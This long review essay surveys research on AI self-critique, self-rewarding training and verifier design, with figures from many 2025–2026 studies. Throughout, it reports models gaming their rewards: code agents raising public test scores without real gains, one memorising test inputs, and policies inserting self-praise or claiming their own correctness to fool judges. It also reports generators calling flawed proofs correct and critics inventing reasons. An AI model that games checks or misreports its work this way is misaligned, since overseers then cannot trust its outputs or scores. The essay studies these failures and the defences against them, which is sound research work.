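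The problem can arise without a long history. The gap appeared even when author and judge each saw only one earlier round, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments each step saw only the latest draft or feedback. Using a fresh copy of the judge is an easy precaution, but the essay results cover only one task and two models that are now old.

### What reasoning models changed

In 2025 and 2026, reasoning models came to do much of the critique while producing the first answer. Developers train these models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before answering. This reasoning often includes remarks such as "let me check", followed by a correction, so the model has already had a chance to fix its mistakes by the time a separate critic reads the answer.

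In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched for such phrases in the outputs of 21 models. The phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models also gained almost nothing from judging their own finished answers. Lu and colleagues think the early checking leaves little for a later check to find. This is plausible, but the comparison covers four families that differ in many other ways.

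The wider study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems. The critic was a verifier that accepted or rejected each answer, and after a rejection the model made a new attempt instead of revising the old one. Lu and colleagues measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the earlier example, 60% of all the sums were right. The judge accepted 50 right sums and 10 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted sums were right and the gain was 23 points. Verifier gain is roughly how much accuracy would improve if the model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer.

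Models gained least from verifying their own answers and most from having a model from a different family verify them. A verifier accepted more wrong answers the more closely its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking. Training for reasoning made models better at solving problems and at judging other families' answers, but it also made them accept a larger share of their own wrong answers.

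As with RealCritic, some of the cross-family advantage may come from stronger models judging weaker ones. The link with similarity is better evidence for shared blind spots, though it is a correlation.

Longer reasoning might also hurt accuracy if the model reaches the right answer and then argues itself out of it. Some researchers have inferred this from curves showing that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) tested it directly in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They interrupted a small, 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as it worked on competition mathematics problems and asked for its current answer. At 379 points where that answer was right, they had the model continue from the point of interruption four separate times.

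Continuing lost an average of 3.6% of the right answers, so h in the formula is about that size, far below the 19% of right answers that revision made wrong for Llama-3.1-8B. All four continuations kept the answer at 348 of the 379 points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Always stopping at the best moment would have raised this model's accuracy by only 1.8 points, and would require knowing the right answer.

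The curves fell mostly because attempts at easy problems finish early, leaving mainly attempts at hard ones. Between about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) of working, accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 8.3 points, while the attempts that continued through that range improved by 8.5 points. Zhou and colleagues found similar improvement in other models of up to 8 billion parameters, but did not test the much larger models that most people use.

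They also inserted a false critique into the middle of the model's working, in a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. The model was right only 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when it could keep reasoning, almost the same as without the false critique. So an invented fault may do most damage in a loop that asks for a revised answer straight away, and much less where the model can check the critique first.

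### Critics that can see test results

Programming agents seem better placed, because they can run their code and read the results. But the tests may cover only part of what the user wants. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts by three leading models to improve code step by step. The agents saw their scores on a public set of tasks, while the researchers kept a hidden set for the real evaluation. An attempt counted as reward hacking if the public score rose without a gain on the hidden set.

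This happened in 73.8% of attempts on KernelBench, where the task is to write faster programs for graphics chips, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, where the task is to write better algorithms. It became more common as the agents took more steps, rising from 26.4% after 10 to 57.8% after 100.

The researchers then added a self-critique prompt, either at random or after a sudden jump in the public score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that the prompt reduced reward hacking by about 17 to 19 points in some KernelBench cases. It had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench, and in some settings reward hacking increased. One possible reason for the difference is that some tricks, such as skipping part of a calculation, are visible in the code, while an algorithm that happens to suit the public cases may look legitimate, and a critic that can't see the hidden cases has little evidence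 against it.

More rounds of testing don't solve this either. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of single features. Hidden tests combined these features, for example in a database query that joins two tables and then groups the results. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Further search did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

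Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. Some of the hacking was blatant, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent that honestly builds each feature and fails to make them work together would produce the same gap. In either case, the visible tests add information only about single features, not about how they combine.

### Does new information have to enter the loop?

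*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) makes the strongest claim about information, arguing that a model that only rereads its own text has nothing new to learn from, so its revisions must settle into rephrasing. DeVilling tested this by asking three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to improve their answers ten times, in 144 sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Half the sequences included one outside check at the third round, such as a calculation or a factual lookup.

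Without the check, the edit distance between successive drafts (the number of changes needed to turn one into the next, scaled for length) fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. Accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. With the check, edit distance rose by 28%, from 0.148 just before it to 0.190 just after.

This is a small study by one independent researcher, with six sequences for each combination of model, task and condition. Edit distance is also a weak measure of progress, because it falls both when a model is stuck and when the answer is finished. Adding the result of a calculation to the prompt would probably change the next draft whether or not it helped, so the rebound shows that the text began to change again but not that it moved towards the right answer. Only 9 of 24 unchecked sequences from GPT-4o-mini stalled,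 meaning that they fell below DeVilling's threshold for a plateau.

The better evidence for his conclusion comes from the experiments that measured correctness. Huang and colleagues' losses became gains when they used known answers, and Xu and colleagues' did when they used error marks based on a reference translation. In Madaan and colleagues' mathematics task, the loop began to work once an outside source identified the wrong answers. But as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out, gains from outside feedback don't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

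A closed loop can improve an answer by using information that the model has but did not apply the first time. A second look can catch an arithmetic slip, or a missing word when the prompt lists the required words. Zhou and colleagues' models improved their answers by reasoning for longer, with no outside help, and DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to verify proofs, improves its own proofs by refining them. A closed loop helps much less when the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or when the critic can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

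Outside information can also be used before the loop begins, to decide which answers to revise. Zhang used questions with known answers to train small classifiers that predict from a first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers that the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising only the selected answers produced no gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the surviving records can't confirm that every classifier was tested only on questions it had not already seen.

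## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts?

In self-rewarding training, a score that is too high changes the model's weights and can affect every later answer, whereas in self-refinement it spoils one answer. The name comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which Yuan, Pang and colleagues repeatedly trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers it had scored itself. Other researchers have since applied the idea to mathematics and code, where known answers and test runs can show whether higher scores reflect better work.

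### A check the judge never sees

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran this kind of loop on GSM8K with models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the reference answer, and those scoring at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Zhou used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one accepted and one rejected, then ran a second round with the updated model.

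Meanwhile, a program compared the model's final answers with the known answers on separate test questions. The results of this hidden check never entered a prompt or a reward, so training could not exploit them. On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2% (the later figures are averages of three runs). When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

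Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy to 20% by switching off its reasoning mode and having it return only a final answer and a short trace. With reasoning allowed, the models scored between 76% and 88% on school mathematics. The restriction gave the judge many wrong answers to assess without changing the type of question.

The judge was already unreliable before training. The gap between its verdicts and the truth grew from 50.7 points to 73.5, so training added less than a third of the final gap.

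### Where the gap comes from

The gap depends on three numbers. Write a for the policy's accuracy, f for the judge's false-positive rate and m for its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) of all answers correctly and (1 − a)f of them wrongly. Adding these gives the pass rate, and subtracting a leaves

gap = (1 − a)f − am

Before training, a was 0.209 and f was 0.651. The judge accepted 96.4% of right answers, so m was 0.036. The pass rate was therefore

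0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

and the gap was

0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507

Out of every 100 answers, then, the judge accepted about 20 right ones and 51 or 52 wrong ones. In the run that Zhou describes in detail, training raised f to 0.906 and barely changed the other two numbers. Almost all the growth in the gap came from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

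These rates may also explain why accuracy stayed flat. Only 28% of the answers the judge accepted were right, compared with 3% of those it rejected. If accepted and rejected answers were paired at random, about 70% of the pairs would rank one wrong answer above another, and about 27% would rank a right answer above a wrong one. A pair of wrong answers trains the model toward the judge's preferences but gives it no information about which answer is correct. These estimates are rough because both answers in each real pair were to the same question, and some questions are harder than others.

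The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. The table compares this limit with the gaps Zhou measured after training. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no reasoning | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6 |
| 8B, no reasoning | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
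| 4B, with reasoning | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 | not given |

An accurate policy has a small gap even when the judge is poor, because it gives the judge few wrong answers to accept. In the third row, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, the gap was negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

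The ceiling, which Zhou presents as a falsifiable prediction, is mostly arithmetic, since no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. Only the assumption that accuracy won't fall during training could have proved false, and it is what allows the ceiling to be calculated in advance from the starting accuracy. Zhou also predicts that training will push the gap close to the ceiling only when the policy is weak, and the results in the four settings match this prediction.

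### What the controls rule out

Zhou repeated the training and changed only the reward, which came from an exact match with the known answer instead of from the judge. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than one point. With the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in the matching comparison while accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts and not from DPO itself.

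In the same control, even perfect labels raised accuracy by only 3 points, so this short training could not teach the model much, whatever labels it used. The main result, flat accuracy, is therefore poor evidence that a model can never learn from its own verdicts.

Training made the answers themselves more convincing. Because judge and policy share weights, it could also have made the judge more lenient, so Zhou scored the answers from before and after training with the original, frozen judge. Its false-positive rate still rose, from 65% to 89% for the 4B model and from 44% to 93% for the 8B model. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before. They were cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

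These answers also fooled judges that were not used in the training. The table gives the percentage of the 4B policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

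In the run shown, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers; the average over three runs was 65%. If the judges had made independent mistakes, the panel would have accepted 47% in that run. Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two judges caught almost no additional wrong answers. According to Zhou, this happens because all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, and any panel that relies on plausibility will accept an answer that looks plausible enough.

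Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%, and that of a 14B judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. But much of the weakness the judges share existed before training. Every judge in the table already accepted about half of the wrong answers or more, and Llama's rate rose by only 9 points during training.

The inflation doesn't happen every time. Zhou ran the loop five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise. In those three runs, the share of outputs that hit the length limit went from 14% to at least 40%. A developer who looked only for padding would miss the pattern in Qwen, where the wrong answers that passed the judge grew shorter.

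Selection can also inflate a judge's scores without any training, as Xu and colleagues found with translations. Zhou had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge them. Zhou picked at random among the programs the model accepted and checked the results with hidden unit tests. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the test results grew from 20 points with one program per problem to 59 points with 16, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

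### Answering before judging

In a 128-question test by Zhou, a judge told to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer when unsure still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. In commit-first judging, the judge must write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accepts only if the two match. This reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

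The reasoning behind this is simple. Suppose the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the one it is judging. It will then accept a wrong answer only when it happens to make exactly the same mistake, which cannot occur more often than it makes a mistake of any kind. Writing s for the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong,

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s

With s at 0.93, the rate should be at most 7%, but it was 71.9% for the judge that Zhou told to solve the problem first. Either the judge never solved the problem, or the answer in front of it influenced its solution, an effect Zhou calls anchoring.

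Hiding the policy's answer from the judge until the judge had solved the problem itself worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before training and 1.0% after. It also accepted 97% of right answers. When Zhou used this verdict as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy again stayed flat, so the better reward prevented the inflation but did not make the policy more capable.

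The method's main limit is that the judge must be able to solve the problem. Here it solved 93% of the questions, while the policy, which had to answer without reasoning, solved 21%. In ordinary self-critique, the model can reason both when it answers and when it judges, so the judge loses this advantage. As a judge, a model with a consistent misconception will commit to the same wrong answer it gave as the policy, and then accept it. In the coding test, answering first reduced an 8B judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but increased a 1.7B judge's gap from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

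Some of the improvement may also come from extra reasoning. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on. Commit-first judging needs answers that a program can compare, which excludes essays and most advice. The evidence comes from a single author and mostly from school mathematics, and the fall from 71.9% to 1.2% was measured on 128 questions.

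### Early gains and late collapse

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, obtained a very different result on the same mathematics test. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which has no instruction training. After each solution, they asked the model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward. Training compared the rewards of six solutions to the same question, as in GRPO. The judge was always the current version of the policy.

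Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. A model that trained on known answers did about equally well, and the result held across six runs. The outcome probably differs from that of Zhou's experiment partly because this model could write out its reasoning. It may have learned to use an ability it already had, which Zhou's answer format suppressed. The two experiments also differ in training method, length and form of reward, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the contrast.

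Rentschler and Roberts then kept training well after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions became formulaic and drifted from the problem. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The form of the reward may help explain why the collapse came late. If all six solutions to a question are correct, a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong gives them the same score, so the model isn't updated. Rewards based on the model's probability of "Yes" almost never tie. If that probability is 0.99 for one solution and 0.90 for another, training favours the first. When nearly all solutions are right, such differences may depend mainly on wording.

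The obvious defences had mixed success:

- **Freezing the judge.** Accuracy was about the same whether the judge was the current model or a frozen copy of the original. With frozen judges from two other model families, accuracy peaked and then declined.
- **Using several judges.** Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from the policy and three frozen models of other families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.
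- **Stopping early.** This avoids the collapse, but someone needs known answers to see when accuracy has peaked. The judge also remains as easy to fool as before.
- **Showing the judge some known answers.** Including the correct answer in 10% of the judge's prompts kept accuracy stable. With 1% there was only a slight decline.

The last result is surprising, because the judge could still reward a persuasive wrong solution on 99% of the prompts. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. But their test problems are all similar, so what the judge learns from a few can easily apply to the rest. Known answers to a few math problems might help much less if the judge were grading essays.

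### Answers that praise themselves

Other developers have seen policies produce text aimed at the judge in similar ways. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a policy that predicts what software will return after an agent's action, such as the output of a command. A language-model judge scored the predictions for accuracy, realism and other qualities. The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. The judge didn't have to share the policy's weights for this to happen, so the problem isn't confined to self-judging.

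In response, the developers based a tenth of the reward on programs that check whether an output is right, and told the judge to require an exact match wherever the output is predictable. They also removed the policy's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction, so that praise there could not affect the score. They report that training became stable with all three changes, but do not report how much each one reduced the self-praise.

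A model can still learn to exploit a judge that uses detailed marking criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, as training went on, the model increasingly stated that its answers met the criteria, even when the required derivation was missing. The judge could still give these answers high scores. A better judge may not be enough to prevent this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges that followed the criteria preferred the trained model, while strong judges without them preferred the original. The gains were concentrated in criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness. If the criteria omit an important fault, a careful judge will apply them correctly and still reward the wrong answer.

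### Which errors do the most damage?

A judge can err by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones, and the two mistakes have different effects on training. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes four answers to a question, and only the first is right. If the judge rejects all four, the model learns nothing from the question. If it accepts the first and second, training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. Rejecting right answers can also teach the model mistakes when the judge accepts other answers in the group, but more often it only wastes the question.

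*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) tested this on arithmetic problems. During training, the model rewarded whichever answer was most common among its own attempts, and the researchers used the known answers to correct some of these rewards. Without corrections, accuracy reached 57.6%. Correcting the rewards for all the right answers that had received too little raised accuracy to 74.8%. Correcting the rewards for only 30% of the wrong answers that had received too much raised it to 75.4%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%.

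This difference may arise partly because excessive rewards were more common, so correcting them removed more errors. But when Tan and colleagues tested artificial errors and kept the total amount of error the same, excessive rewards again did more harm.

Tan and colleagues trace the excess to confidence. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 14 of 16 attempts, it probably also rates that answer highly as a judge. Rewarding the answer makes it more common and the next verdict more favourable, which they call a self-confirming loop. The loop was strongest when the reward came from agreement among the model's answers. Asking the model for a verdict instead weakened the link between confidence and reward overall, but the link could remain strong for wrong answers.

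When a developer uses a critic's verdicts to punish bad actions, false alarms become the greater worry. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter agent on simulated customer-service tasks and penalised each action that broke a rule. The agent failed every task at first, so the penalties supplied most of the information for training. In one version, a fixed program detected the violations. In the others, the agent's own model detected them, either as it changed during training or as a frozen copy.

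The self-critic seemed excellent as a detector. It caught every violation, and 94% of the actions it flagged were violations. But with its verdicts as the penalty, the agent completed none of the tasks and still committed about 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 with the fixed program. The frozen copy did as badly as the changing one, so Li and Shi rule out critic drift and blame the 6% of flags that were false alarms. They call this 6% a false-positive rate, but it is a share of flags, not the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts.

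The results don't establish that the 6% was responsible. Even with the fixed program, task success averaged only 33%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three runs. One complete success and two complete failures would produce these numbers. Adding 6% random false alarms to the fixed program's flags would test this more directly.

In a second experiment in the same paper, on an airline customer-service benchmark, a self-critic predicted which attempts had failed much better than a set of written rules did. It scored 0.63 on F1, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, while the rules scored 0.23. But when the same self-critique was used as the training reward, the agent ended up with no successes, whereas training on the actual outcome raised average reward from 0.09 to 0.50. A critic that is useful for finding failures in a fixed set of attempts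 can still fail when the agent learns from its verdicts, because training changes the attempts it has to judge.

### Where self-reward helps

Training on their own verdicts does improve some models. The table summarises five experiments in which Tan and colleagues included this method as a comparison. It shows the average percentage of correct answers, with the results of the same training using known answers in the last column.

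| Model and material | Before training | Self-judged | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition mathematics | 25.7 | 13.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics | 13.5 | 10.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 41.5 | 48.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 30.7 | 41.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions from many subjects | 48.7 | 52.8 | 56.4 |

Self-judging helped in three cases and hurt in two. It improved results about half as much as known answers did on the mixed questions, but only about an eighth as much in the first arithmetic experiment. Both losses came on competition mathematics, where a model may find it especially hard to recognise a wrong solution. Starting accuracy was also lowest in these two cases, so the results can't show whether the material or the model's weakness caused the losses.

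Training on its own verdicts improved the Qwen model's arithmetic but reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 89.2% to 70.6%. The model had become more reliable on some problems but no longer found the answer to others. Training on known answers raised the share to 95.5%.

Self-judging can also teach a model something that training on known answers alone does not. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on reading-comprehension questions with known answers, and in one version they added a reward for answers that the model itself judged to be supported by the passage. On passages that contradict common knowledge, where the task is to follow the passage, accuracy was 61.8% with known answers alone and 70.4% with the extra reward. But on ordinary reading questions, the extra reward lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0%.

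*RLSR* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning on a model's own scores improved its performance without reference answers. Zhou's formula is compatible with such gains. Even the unreliable judge in the main experiment accepted 96% of right answers but only 65% of wrong ones, so its verdicts carried some information about correctness. If the policy had started at 90% accuracy and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, about 4% of randomly matched pairs would have ranked one wrong answer above another, compared with about 70% at the policy's actual accuracy.

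## How can a critic cheat on its own training reward?

A critic can learn to exploit its training reward, much as the policy in self-rewarding training learns to write answers that a judge will accept. Developers usually reward a critic when its verdict matches a known label and don't grade its explanation, so it can earn the full reward for a correct verdict with invented reasons. Those reasons will mislead people who rely on them and models that use them to revise their answers.

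### The right score for the wrong reason

Suppose a verifier grades a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The proof consists of three examples, n = 1, 2 and 3, which give 2, 6 and 12, followed by the conclusion that the claim always holds. An expert gives the proof 0, because three examples can't prove a claim about every number.

The verifier grades the proof three times. It first gives 0 for the same reason as the expert. It then gives 0 again, but because it miscalculates 3² + 3 as 11, an odd number. The third time, it gives 0.5 because it classifies the reliance on only three examples as a minor gap.

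If the reward is 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and the expert's, these attempts earn 1, 1 and 0.5. The invented arithmetic mistake earns as much as the correct explanation, and twice as much as the third attempt, which found the real fault. GRPO would make the first two attempts more probable and the third less probable.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a proof verifier with this reward. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a reasoning model write and refine proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scored 0. The verifier had to summarise any faults and then give its own score. Its reward was

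R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s′ is the verifier's score, s is the expert's, and R_format checks that the reply has the required layout. Shao and colleagues name the loophole themselves: on a flawed proof, the verifier can predict the correct score while inventing faults, and still receive the full reward. Inventing a fault in a correct proof is riskier, because the lower score that goes with it reduces the reward.

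### Grading the critique

To close the loophole, DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier. Experts graded the verifier's critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults existed and whether they justified the score. A second model learned to predict these grades, and DeepSeek added its output to the verifier's reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

In the example above, the critique with the invented arithmetic mistake should now earn 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. If DeepSeek had averaged the score and meta rewards instead of multiplying them, the critique would still have earned 0.5.

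On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier that measured this improvement also supplied the reward, so the critiques may have become more truthful or only better at getting high scores from it. Expert grades for critiques from before and after training would show which. The starting figure of 0.85 suggests that most critiques were already acceptable, and Shao and colleagues don't report how often the first verifier invented faults.

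The meta-verifier's training has the same gap. Its reward depends on its format and its grade, so it can give the right grade for a bad reason. This does less direct harm, because only the grade enters the verifier's reward. But grades reached by a shortcut may become unreliable when the verifier starts to write different kinds of critique.

### Rewarding a model for admitting mistakes

DeepSeek then trained a proof generator with the verifier's score as the reward. When the generator had to write and assess a proof in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could still repair a proof when the verifier pointed out the flaws.

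The developers therefore added a reward for honest self-assessment. For a reply in the right format, the total was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-critique)

The verifier both scored the proof and graded the self-critique, as DeepSeek had by then trained it to do. The table shows some possible rewards, assuming each honest self-critique gets a quality grade of 1.

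| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Calls it correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Calls it fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Reports them and gives 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Fatally flawed | Admits this and gives 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Calls it correct | 0 |

If a proof is either correct or fatally flawed, calling it correct has the higher expected reward only when it is more likely than not to be correct. A generator could also easily get a reward of 0.24 by writing a hopeless proof and admitting it, but an honest attempt with minor errors gets much more. The weights therefore reward finding and fixing faults before submitting.

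If the verifier accepts a flawed proof, the generator gets the full reward both for the proof and for falsely claiming that the proof is correct. DeepSeek started the generator from the verifier's weights, so the two models may well miss the same errors.

### Checking the system from outside

DeepSeek graded several of its results with the same verifier it used to train the generator. These include a comparison with models from OpenAI and Google on 91 in-house problems and a test in which the generator refined its proofs up to seven times. The results show improvement only by the standards the generator was trained to meet.

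The competition results are better evidence, because mathematical experts graded the final proofs. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It also solved four of six problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth.

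A verifier that mostly rewarded persuasive nonsense would probably not produce these scores. When the model fully solved a problem, its proof passed all 64 checks, and when it did not, the model typically identified genuine faults in its proof. But the three competitions had only 24 problems, and the experts graded the best proof for each, so the results are much weaker evidence of how often the verifier invents faults in an ordinary proof.

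Experts had a smaller role in the later training. In the last two rounds, an automatic process replaced their labels entirely:

1. The verifier wrote several independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reported a fault, the system ran several meta-verifications and kept the critique if most of them confirmed the fault.
3. If enough confirmed critiques gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no critique contained a confirmed fault, the proof received 1. The system discarded the remaining cases, though the process also allowed for sending them to experts.

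As in a chain of critiques, the checks may all miss the same fault if they share a blind spot. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the mistake. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks agreed well with experts, but they give no figure.

### How often are the reasons wrong?

Many judges choose between two responses instead of scoring one, so they can often be right by guessing. A judge that can correctly assess 60 out of 100 comparisons and guesses at random on the rest will get about 80 right, a quarter of them by luck.

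In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with critiques written by people. When the judge's verdict was correct, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. These rates may be too high, because a valid reason that the human annotator didn't mention could count as a flaw. In competition mathematics, where a model has to produce an answer instead of picking one of two, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

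In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that human experts preferred. o3 found that the other response broke the length limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini praised the chosen response's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check the length.

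They then trained judges with two different rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a measure of how well the judge's reasons matched an expert's list. The table shows the percentage of human reasons the judges recovered.

| Test | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, code, science and multilingual tasks | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
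| Creative writing, different annotators | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |

Rewarding verdicts alone made the critic's reasons worse, even though it reached nearly the same verdict reward during training as the combined reward did. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell almost to zero.

Much of the gain in the first row may come from the judges learning what those annotators tend to mention, since the gain on creative writing was only 1.4 points. They also became more accurate, which is harder to explain that way. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the larger judge scored 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% with the verdict reward alone.

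The paper calls correct verdicts with bad reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that hides its aims from its developers, but a judge can produce these results without hiding its aims, by learning a shortcut that often leads to the right label.

### Rewards for reasons can also fail

A critic can also exploit a reward for the reasons it gives. In their work on human feedback, Wang and colleagues first rewarded the share of an annotator's points that a critique covered. The critic then listed far too many points, and its benchmark results fell. They switched to F1, which also penalises points the annotator didn't make. Late in long training runs, the critic began to repeat points, so the reward for reasons rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then told the grading model to check for repetition first.

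Rewarding only the reasons fails in another way. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* removed the verdict from the reward, the judge started to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. The reward has to depend on both, so this method and DeepSeek's multiply the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict.

Wang and colleagues give a smaller bonus for reasons, and only when the verdict is correct. Their seven test scores average 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (They report 64.8% for the first average, which doesn't match the seven scores.) When wrong verdicts also earned the bonus, the average was 62.8%.

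They also tested whether a model could grade critiques without seeing a human one. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right grade 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. When they compared each critique's main points with a human critique, they reached 92%, 86% and 73%. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that DeepSeek's expert grades were important, because prompting a model to act as a meta-judge was much less reliable.

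Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, try to do without human explanations while keeping human labels for the verdicts. Their method, DeCert, splits a judge's explanation into separate claims and gives it three scores between 0 and 1:

- Soundness (S) measures whether the evidence supports the claims. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- Coverage (C) measures whether the explanation deals with the important differences between the responses. A separate model lists these differences without seeing the explanation.
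- Decision support (D) measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, even if everything the explanation leaves open counts against it.

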